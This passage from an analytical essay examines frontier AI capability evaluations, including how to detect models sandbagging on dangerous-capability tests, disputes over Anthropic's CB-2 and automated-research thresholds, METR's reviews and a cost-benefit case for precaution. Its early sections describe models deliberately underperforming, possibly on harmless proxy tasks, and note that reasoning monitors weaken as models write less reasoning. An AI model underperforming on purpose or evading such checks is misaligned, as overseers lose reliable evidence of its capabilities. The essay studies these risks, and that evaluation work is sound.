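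Removing the label is less useful when a task's content reveals its purpose, as with a question about a dangerous virus. Testers can instead use harmless tasks that need similar skills. In one of OpenAI's tests for novel weapons, the model predicts how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60, so refusals probably don't explain the low result. Mythos 5.1's original ideas were weak in harmless exercises as well as dangerous ones, which suggests a real limit in ability. A model could still hold back on both kinds of task if it recognised the harmless one as a proxy.

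Further training is currently the most promising check for whether a model is holding back. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that was holding back. Some normal models also improved, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This hardly matters for ruling out a capability, because the developer needs the model's best score regardless of why it scored lower before.

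The method did not work with demonstrations of other kinds of task, and nobody should write a correct demonstration of how to design a novel weapon. Taylor and colleagues also warn that performance may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform than in a model that came to underperform in some other way.

Evaluators can also measure a model's internal activity instead of relying on its words. In the same exercise, probes did better than reading transcripts but also raised false alarms about normal models. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes vary from model to model and struggle to generalise across kinds of deception, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Another technique adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't holding back, so a higher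 score suggests that the noise disrupted something that was keeping the score down. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

Developers can compare test results with the model's performance in ordinary use, which test designers don't control. If customers regularly used a model to find serious software flaws after it had failed tests of that skill, the developer would know that something was wrong with the tests. This comparison works well for hacking and AI research, where legitimate users give the model much the same work as the tests do. In biology, it can only cover related skills, such as vaccine design. Most of the evidence also arrives after release.

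### How large the problem is now

High scores are the best reason to think that large-scale sandbagging is not happening. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, and Mythos 5.1 far outscored human experts on virology questions. Neither result fits a model that systematically fails dangerous-capability tests. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that a model would struggle to disguise major sandbagging across so many different tests with established baselines. But he thinks a model could use fairly simple strategies to get through the tests without its misalignment being detected, if it had settled on those strategies unnoticed during training.

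High scores are weaker evidence against a model holding back slightly and selectively. Astra would have had to score 25 points lower on the virology questions to fall below OpenAI's warning level. But on a test of predicting whether modified gene-therapy viruses will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. The most likely explanation is that neither model is good enough at the task, but holding back modestly would also produce a result like this. Further training and paired comparisons are therefore most worthwhile on tests where the score falls just short of the threshold.

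The evidence may also become harder to collect. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. As models need less written reasoning, monitors that read it will have less to examine, and a clean audit like Anthropic's will be less reassuring.

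## How evidence becomes a verdict that a threshold is crossed

Even if evaluators knew exactly how much a model helps, they would still have to decide whether it can "significantly help" a team of ordinary biologists produce a new weapon. Suppose the team has a 2% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it. One evaluator might call the help significant because the team's chance has risen by half, and another might disagree because the team would still fail 97 times in 100.

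The exact wording of a threshold matters a great deal. Anthropic rewrote CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's April system card, gives the earlier wording.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team |
| What the model does | "Significantly" helps them | Substitutes for scarce human expertise |
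| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Catastrophic |

The September version requires more from the model but covers less extreme weapons, so a model could meet either version without meeting the other. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the April wording, that finding comes close to meeting the threshold, and the main remaining question is how severe the weapons could be. The finding isn't enough under the September wording, because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing any of them.

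In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Mowshowitz also expects developers to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it is obviously risky but technically below it. The new CB-2 wording made one part of the threshold easier to meet, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding an unwelcome verdict.

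### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September verdict that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 depended mainly on people's judgement. The model did well on both automated tests for novel weapons, the RNA design task and a task that involves predicting whether modified gene-therapy viruses will assemble properly. On the second, its own knowledge was enough to beat a specialised protein model. Anthropic regards both skills as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel weapons, so high scores could not establish that the model had crossed the threshold, although low scores would have supported the verdict that it had not.

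The expert panels gave mixed ratings. On Anthropic's scale, the three chemists' verdicts correspond to 3, 3 and 0. Their median is 3, but their mean is 2, which is also the biologists' median. The experts rated scenarios they had developed with the model, so the chemists may have disagreed because the model gave them different help or because they had different standards.

The single 0 is weak evidence of safety. If two experts out of three can get specialist-level help from a model, some attackers probably can too. The panels' main support for "not crossed" is that nobody gave the model a 4. That would be stronger evidence from a larger panel. Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence thought that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. If nine experts all withhold a 4, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would give one is:

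1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%

For the three chemists alone, the bound is 63%. Anthropic would need 59 experts to bring it below 5%, and the bound would hold only if those experts were typical of their field.

The exercise on protecting rice is harder to reconcile with the verdict. Two teams with plant specialists and three teams of general microbiologists all worked with the model for 16 hours. The specialist teams did only slightly better, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

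Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical details, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes that was missing from the model's output.

This result looks like evidence that the model can substitute for scarce expertise, at least in planning. Under CB-2, a team with the model has to do what would otherwise take a world-leading specialist. These generalists faced a harder comparison, because the specialists they competed against had the model too. But Anthropic describes those specialists only as plant pathologists, and they may not have been among the world's best.

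Five teams are also too few to show much about whether expertise mattered. If it made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten. That result would therefore have been only weak evidence that expertise still mattered, and the graders' difficulty in telling the teams apart is also weak evidence that it didn't. The earlier exercise with Mythos 5 has the same problem. Generalist teams took the top two places out of six, which would happen by chance one time in five.

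### Why Anthropic concluded "not crossed"

The CB-2 threshold covers the whole path from design to deployment, so a model that helps with almost every stage does not cross it if one stage still requires a world-leading specialist. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 has weaknesses that would leave a team needing such a specialist, and it lists four.

The model's original ideas were weak, and its strategic judgement was poor. It built on whatever framing the user supplied, even a bad one, and missed how errors compound over a long project. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers. It stated guesses as firm figures and wrote plans that ignored limits on laboratory space and staff.

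The verdict depends mostly on two of these weaknesses, the model's lack of original ideas and its poor strategic judgement, which are also the hardest to measure. Original ideas and strategic judgement are much of what a world-leading specialist contributes, so a team whose model lacks them would still have a reason to recruit one. Misreported papers and unrealistic plans support the verdict less well. Anthropic says that catching such errors takes expertise, but a competent specialist with ordinary experience could catch many of them, and a well-resourced team can hire several such specialists.

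Results still depended on who was using the model, which also supports Anthropic's position. The experts rated their own scenarios as largely feasible, while Anthropic's STEM Fellows, given a similar design task and similar instructions, produced plans that were only marginally feasible. They found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. If the model could replace expertise, the user's background should have mattered less. But the generalists in the rice exercise did much better relative to specialists, perhaps because each team had a dedicated expert in using language models. The Fellows' result may therefore partly reflect how well they used the model, as in the laboratory trial with novices.

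Overall, the evidence makes "not crossed" more likely than not, but it doesn't rule out a crossing with high confidence.

### What would have supported the opposite verdict

Anthropic has not published a result that would by itself lead it to declare the CB-2 threshold crossed. The rice exercises can hardly have been decisive, since Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 despite their opposite results.

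A better comparison would follow the wording of the threshold. Generalists with the model could compete against world-leading specialists without it on several varied, harmless problems. With four teams on each side, if the two groups were equally good, all four specialist teams would finish ahead of all four generalist teams only once in 70 tries. That result would therefore be good evidence that the model is no substitute for the specialists. If the generalists consistently matched the specialists across the problems, a verdict of "not crossed" would be hard to defend, at least for the planning stages.

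Evaluators could improve the expert ratings in a similar way by mixing in advice written by leading specialists, without telling the raters which advice came from the model. Ratings of the specialists' advice would show what a 4 looks like in practice. If the raters gave the model's advice equally high marks, that would be direct evidence that the model can substitute for a specialist. If the specialists' advice also received a median of 2, the model's median of 2 would no longer be reassuring.

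Neither comparison would cover the laboratory work. To test that, evaluators could have a laboratory build a harmless design that generalists had produced with the model, and record how often a specialist had to step in. This would take much longer than a planning exercise, so it would work better as an occasional check than as a test for every release.

### Newer system cards

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 with some new evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the November system card's results from two new exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. With so few participants, these shares (81% and 88%) are too close to September's seven out of nine (78%) to show a change.

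Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This is a large saving of labour, but CB-2 is about scarce expertise, so a model could save a team months of routine work and still leave it dependent on one exceptional scientist.

The feasibility scores are more relevant, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10. The highest-rated report overall came from a team with expertise in these viruses. Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation was. The November results strengthen the case that the model's plans fall short, but they don't show how feasible a plan would have to be to change the verdict.

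Mowshowitz doubted that this method would catch a crossing in advance. Each new model looks like a modest improvement on the last, so no single release seems to cross the line. Five successive gains of 10%, for example, compound to 61%. Comparing new models with a fixed standard, such as the work of leading specialists, would make a gradual crossing easier to notice.

### The outside review of the biology verdict

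The outside reviewers agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.1 but objected that it depended too much on the subjective judgement of a few experts, particularly the three chemists. They also warned that slow exercises with people might become impractical as models improve faster, and noted that Anthropic had apparently added no automated tests for CB-2 since late May.

More experts would help with the statistical problem by reducing the influence of any one unusual rater, but they would not settle what "substitute for scarce expertise" means. A panel of 60 could still split over whether advice at the level of a good specialist is enough. New automated tests would also have limited value as long as Anthropic treats success on them as necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold.

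The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological risk. Frontier Design Group helped run the rice exercise, independent experts graded it, and Dyno Therapeutics scored the RNA task, but Anthropic published no outside group's conclusion on whether the evidence as a whole supported the verdict. The reviewers had only the public evidence. They wanted an assessor to see all the private data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

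### METR's review of the case on automated research

METR has done this kind of review for a different hazard, the automation of research and development (R&D). One concern is that AI systems could speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low".

The argument was that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not fully automate AI research. AI research served as an early indicator for other fields, so the model was unlikely to automate those either, and the risk of catastrophe was therefore very low. The claim about replacing a researcher depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests.

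METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found significant problems with this argument. The key survey question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey results would have been the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%, but only 0.1% would support calling the risk "very low".

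Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

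Following up only on the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. If two employees misread the question and answered too high, and two others misread it and answered too low, the follow-up would correct only the high answers. METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage low answers, because the main table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see". After running its own trials of AI's effect on programmers, METR doubted that people can judge such effects accurately.

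METR also found gaps in the later steps. AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but said Anthropic needed to argue for this explicitly.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

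The distinction matters because much of the reassuring evidence came after release. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public experience with it. A poorly supported verdict may turn out to be right, but the same method could produce a wrong verdict about the next model.

In a limited reply, Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up and "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the report had counted this missing answer as a no. It expected Anthropic to correct the count, and dropped that objection from an updated version of its review. The objections to the survey's design and to the wider argument remained. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%", along with direct measures of the pace of research.

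### A threshold with a number in it

By September, Anthropic was using two partly numerical conditions for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

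Anthropic's internal test CoBench can help show that a model does not meet the first condition. Testers give the model a historical snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and the model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects any model that could replace its researchers to score at least 85%, and it reports that Mythos 5.1 scores lower. Reaching 85% would not prove that a model can replace anyone, but readers know in advance that a score below it is evidence against a crossing. CB-2 has no comparable figure.

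The second condition is harder to apply, because a doubling of individual productivity is not a doubling of progress. In an April survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company put the overall gain in progress below two. Both could be right. If AI makes a share *s* of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by:

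1 / [(1 − s) + s/4]

The result is about 1.8 if *s* is 60% and about 2.1 if *s* is 70%, so a modest disagreement about how much of the work AI speeds up can change the verdict. METR suspected that the staff's estimate of four was too high.

Anthropic's August risk report led to such a disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

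In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

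METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Suppose the pace had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase. AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, below the threshold. If AI accounted for all of the increase, the factor would be two. A numerical threshold makes the disagreement easier to see, but people still have to choose the baseline, the measure, the method of attribution and how long the faster pace must last to count as sustained.

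Anthropic concluded in November that Mythos 5.2 did not cross this threshold either. Mowshowitz rejected that verdict, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. METR's central estimate was close to two, with a wide range, so it doesn't clearly show that the model crossed the threshold, but it is poor support for concluding that the model didn't.

### What independent assessors can and cannot fix

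In its reviews, METR found a miscounted survey answer and separated the strength of Anthropic's argument from the truth of its conclusion. Because METR had access to private evidence, it could also check whether "not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarized the company's own estimate, which readers of the public report could not do.

Reviewers' access to evidence varies greatly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company provided extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".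 That concern is reasonable, since publishing the details might increase the risk under review. But readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions, so they have to trust its judgement.

Reviews can also lag behind model development. METR began its review of the February report on March 6 and sent Anthropic two finished versions on April 27. By then Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover. The review of the mid-July models appeared in November, almost four months later.

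Testing before release is faster but less thorough. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it had not set out to check whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold, so its findings provide evidence for the company's verdict but do not amount to an endorsement.

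An outside assessor may also have reasons to be lenient. METR did the Mythos 5.1 work without pay, which removes one conflict of interest, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. In the February and misalignment reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. It made no redactions in either, and METR published serious criticisms of the February report. METR could say publicly throughout the February review that it was under way, so outsiders might have noticed a veto. For the November assessment, METR reported that Anthropic could redact text and that METR could disclose whether it had done so. Even under these better terms, a developer that chooses its own assessor can choose a less critical one next time.

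Independence also doesn't provide a method for combining the evidence, so a third assessor might only have added another opinion. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Although the two organisations had much of the same information, they described the threshold differently. Anthropic reported a factor below two, while METR found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed.

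METR's claim-by-claim format at least lets readers see where such opinions differ. For each main claim in the February report, METR rated the information and the reasoning separately, then said whether it agreed. An assessor could do the same for CB-2, starting with the disputed chemistry ratings. A second group of chemists could rate the same conversations without seeing the first group's scores. If they also gave one conversation a 0 and the others a 3, the model's help probably varied that much. If they rated all three alike, the original disagreement probably came from the raters.

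## The argument for precaution when tests cannot settle the question

A developer has to decide how to release its model even when assessors read the evidence differently, as Anthropic and METR did. The argument for adopting safeguards without a clear verdict has four premises:

- After substantial study, a real chance remains that the model has the dangerous capability.
- If it does, the harm would be severe and hard to reverse.
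- More study of the same kind would not lower that chance enough before the developer has to decide.
- The proposed safeguards cost less than the harm they should avert on average.

If all four are true, the developer should adopt the safeguards until better evidence arrives. The comparison of costs does most of the work. Let *P* be the remaining chance that the model has the capability, *H* the average harm if it does and nobody restrains it, *s* the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having when:

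P × s × H > C

The premise about further study matters because testing may be a cheaper way to reduce the expected harm than paying *C*.

Governments accepted similar reasoning about the environment in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is one version of the precautionary principle, and the four premises are close to it. Other versions are much stricter. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) opposes activities whose possible harms people do not fully understand. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out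 that Rio requires only cost-effective precautions, whereas stronger versions can require measures that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject.

### What testing is worth

The earlier blind-spot example shows how testing and safeguards can substitute for each other. In that example, the AI model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, the tests had a 10% chance of a shared blind spot, and each working test had a 30% chance of missing the capability. Suppose also that an unguarded dangerous model causes 1,000 units of harm, that safeguards cost 50 units and work fully, and that the tests are free and never flag a safe model.

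Without tests, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected cost of 200 (20% of 1,000). Safeguards cost 50, so the developer should adopt them.

With five tests, the developer can adopt safeguards only if a test flags the model, which happens 17.96% of the time. A dangerous model passes all five tests 2.04% of the time. The expected cost is:

0.1796 × 50 + 0.0204 × 1,000 ≈ 9.0 + 20.4 = 29.4

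The table gives the lowest expected cost for other amounts of testing, and for a harm of 3,000.

| Tests before the decision | Expected cost, harm of 1,000 | Expected cost, harm of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| One | 50 | 50 |
| Two | 44.4 | 50 |
| Five | 29.4 | 50 |
| Unlimited, same kind | 29.0 | 50 |
| Unlimited, with a new method that halves the blind spot | 19.5 | 39.5 |

A single test has no value here, even though it is free and fairly accurate, because its result can't change the developer's decision. A model that passes still has an 8.5% chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm is 85 and the developer should keep the safeguards. The developer would also keep them if the model failed.

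Five tests save 20.6. More tests would save at most another 0.4, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the blind spot. Halving the blind spot would save another 9.5. After five tests, the developer should therefore be willing to pay a good deal for a new method but almost nothing for a sixth test.

If the harm is 3,000, passing the old tests no longer justifies dropping the safeguards. After five passes, the model still has a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm is 75, more than the safeguards' cost of 50. Unlimited tests of the same kind would lower the expected harm only to 73, so no number of them would justify dropping the safeguards. The new method lowers the probability of danger after a pass to 1.2% and the expected harm to 37, so the developer could then drop the safeguards.

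### How sure a developer needs to be

In the example, the developer can drop the safeguards when the chance of danger is below *C*/*H*, which is 5% for a harm of 1,000 and 1.7% for a harm of 3,000. The same five passes are therefore enough to drop the safeguards when the harm is 1,000 but not when it is 3,000, although the evidence about the model is the same.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists never completely verify a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

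One objection is that evaluators should just report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability already accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This reply is not very convincing, because an evaluator who reports a 2.5% chance of danger commits to much less than one who declares the model safe, and readers who disagree about how serious a mistake would be can apply their own cut-offs.

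In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas gives a better reason why the two jobs are hard to separate. Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and the people who use the results may never learn of these choices. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on laboratory questions was 63% or 90% depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. A reader who saw only a final probability could not adjust for that choice. Evaluators should therefore report both the probability and the choices that could have changed it.

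Douglas also points out that adjusting a test's cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test detects 80% of them and clears 90% of the safe ones. With the costs above and a harm of 1,000, relying on the test costs 52 per model, slightly more than putting safeguards on every model. If a more sensitive cut-off detects 95% of the dangerous models but clears only 60% of the safe ones, false alarms rise from 80 to 320, but the cost falls to 35.5 per model because the test misses 10 dangerous models instead of 40.

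To reduce both kinds of error, a developer needs a better test. A more sensitive cut-off also doesn't help when a test misses a capability completely, because no cut-off would then detect it.

### The objection that no model could ever pass

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. If so, some chance of danger remains for every model, including weak ones that have been public for years. A rule requiring precautions whenever testers "cannot rule out" a capability would then apply to every model and give developers no reason to test.

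This is a good objection to a rule based on mere possibility, but the argument above requires the expected harm to exceed the cost of the safeguards. Suppose a small model fails even the easy parts of a dangerous task and resembles older models that people have used for years without trouble, so its prior chance of being dangerous is 0.1%. After five passes, that chance is about 0.01%. With a harm of 1,000, the expected harm is 0.1, which is too small to justify spending 50 on safeguards. The tests have the same blind spot as before, but it matters much less because the model was so unlikely to be dangerous before testing.

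For the most capable models, the objection is closer to the truth. Their prior chance of being dangerous is higher, so nearly all of them may still have a substantial chance of being dangerous after testing. Developers would then have to decide mainly by comparing how bad the harm would be with how burdensome the safeguards would be.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection to such probabilities. They argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this argument as an example of the view that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates.

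The objection has some force, since evaluators have to guess the chance of a blind spot. But they have far more data about whether a particular model can do a particular task than about the future of AI as a whole. They also don't need an exact figure. With a harm of 1,000 and unlimited tests, a pass justifies dropping the safeguards if the chance of a blind spot is below about 21%. Evaluators who can't choose between 5% and 15% would reach the same decision with either. With a harm of 3,000, the cut-off is about 7%, so the choice would matter, and they should say that the decision depends on it. A developer that refuses to estimate the chance still has to release the model with or without safeguards, and leaving them off makes sense only if the chance is low.

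### How bad and how permanent the harm would be

A dangerous capability leads to a catastrophe only if somebody wants to misuse the model, obtains what the model can't supply, and succeeds. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to allow for these conditions by using historical cases and expert judgement to convert test results into expected harm.

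The report considers a scenario in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Such epidemics would be rare, but so large that the average harm would be 12,000 extra deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

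These figures show roughly what *H* could be in real units. If a model had a 2.5% chance of creating this scenario, the expected harm would be 300 deaths or $2.5 billion a year, and fully effective safeguards would be worth having if they cost less than that. The scenario is probably too pessimistic for the models in the Active Site trial. The upper limit of the 95% interval for their effect on novices was 6.9 percentage points, measured on separate, harmless tasks.

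Another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on troubleshooting questions. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 extra deaths a year on average, and more if some of these epidemics were much larger.

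Both estimates depend on expert judgement about events with few precedents, so *H* could easily be wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size was enough to reverse the decision in the worked example. The size of the harm can therefore be as large a source of uncertainty as the tests, and better evaluations of the model would not reduce that uncertainty.

"Hard to reverse" also needs explaining. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls irreversibility a red flag, but Manson, in a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Steel seems to mean only damage that takes a long time to recover from, and doesn't specify how long. For AI models, it helps to separate two questions: whether people can undo the harm, and whether the developer can undo the release. Nobody can undo deaths in an epidemic, and a developer can't recall published weights, as Bengio, Clare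 and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report.

A company that hosts its own model can still correct a mistake, but only if it notices misuse in time. Misuse is easier to notice in time when it is a long series of small cyberattacks than when it is a single biological attack.

### Testing first, with temporary protection

The premise that more study would not help is often false. OpenAI, for example, took only weeks to settle whether Astra met its Critical threshold. When the uncertainty comes from a lack of study, the natural response is to run the missing tests and protect the model in the meantime.

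Suppose that the harm of 1,000 and the safeguards' cost of 50 are totals for one year, spread evenly, and that running five tests takes a month. The developer has three main options:

| Policy | Expected cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Keep the safeguards all year and never test | 50 |
| Release unguarded, test for a month, then decide | 43.6 |
| Use safeguards while testing for a month, then decide | 31.1 |

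A month of safeguards costs about 4, while a month without them has an expected harm of about 17. Temporary safeguards are therefore worthwhile even though the developer will probably remove them. For a model with published weights, the equivalent is a month's delay before release, since the developer can't add safeguards after release.

Temporary precautions can become permanent if nobody runs the tests. A developer can guard against this by listing the tests it still needs and setting a date for the decision. If the answer is still unclear after those tests, the developer can argue for longer-lasting precautions.

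An outside evaluation may also be inconclusive because the evaluators couldn't study the model enough. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and have comprehensive information. If an evaluator at the lowest level can't reach a verdict, the developer should offer more access before concluding that the question can't be answered.

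The opposite mistake is to keep testing when no result would change the decision. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters would double their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. A repeat is valuable to a government that would require costly safeguards if the risk doubled but not if it stayed the same, and much less valuable to one that would require them either way.

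The forecasters' estimates also converged into a notably narrower range after they saw the results of the original trial. Some of this agreement may have come from the forecasters copying one another rather than from the results, because they had also seen each other's forecasts.

### Precautions that cause harm

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids both. He thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, dwell on vivid disasters without asking how likely they are, and assume that nature is safe unless humans interfere.

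All these biases could affect decisions about AI. A filter that blocks biology questions might stop an attack, but it might also delay a vaccine. Nobody can identify the people who would have lived if the vaccine had come sooner, and a natural pandemic can kill as many people as a deliberate one. Restricting models that are good at hacking also hinders defenders, who use them to find flaws before attackers do.

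Sunstein accepts that even a low risk of disaster can justify regulation, and he compares this to spending money to prevent terrorism. He objects to precautions taken without considering the risks they create. In the argument above, *C* therefore has to include the delayed vaccines and unrepaired software as well as the developer's expenses. If a filter averts an expected harm of 75 but requires 50 in spending and causes 40 in lost research, the developer should not use it, because the total of 90 exceeds the harm averted.

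In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel defends the principle against the charge that it leads to paralysis. He rejects the common defence of applying the principle only to dangers supported by some minimum amount of evidence, because a precaution's own dangers may meet the same standard. The principle would then still recommend both for and against the precaution.

Steel's answer is proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. For example, a rule might forbid any action if there is some evidence that it could contribute to mass death. A developer can't use this rule to justify blocking all biology questions, because the block could slow vaccine research, which could also contribute to mass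 death. The developer could use the rule to justify a narrow filter with exemptions for vetted researchers, as long as there is no similar evidence against the filter.

Requiring consistency rules out precautions that defeat their own purpose but doesn't settle how to compare different kinds of harm. Steel holds that climate change could be catastrophic and that a carbon tax costing 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050 would not be. Manson asks what makes something an economic catastrophe and how to compare it with a health catastrophe. Without answers, two people could apply Steel's test to the same filter and disagree. Estimating the harms on both sides is also difficult, but the estimates at least show where the two people disagree.

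Some philosophers base the principle on the "maximin" rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Under this rule, the developer in the worked example would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 999 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases where, among other conditions, nobody knows anything about the probabilities, and the precaution is sure to work and requires very little sacrifice. Decisions about AI safeguards rarely meet these conditions. Steel adds that when the conditions are met, the choice is so easy that most other rules would lead to the same one.

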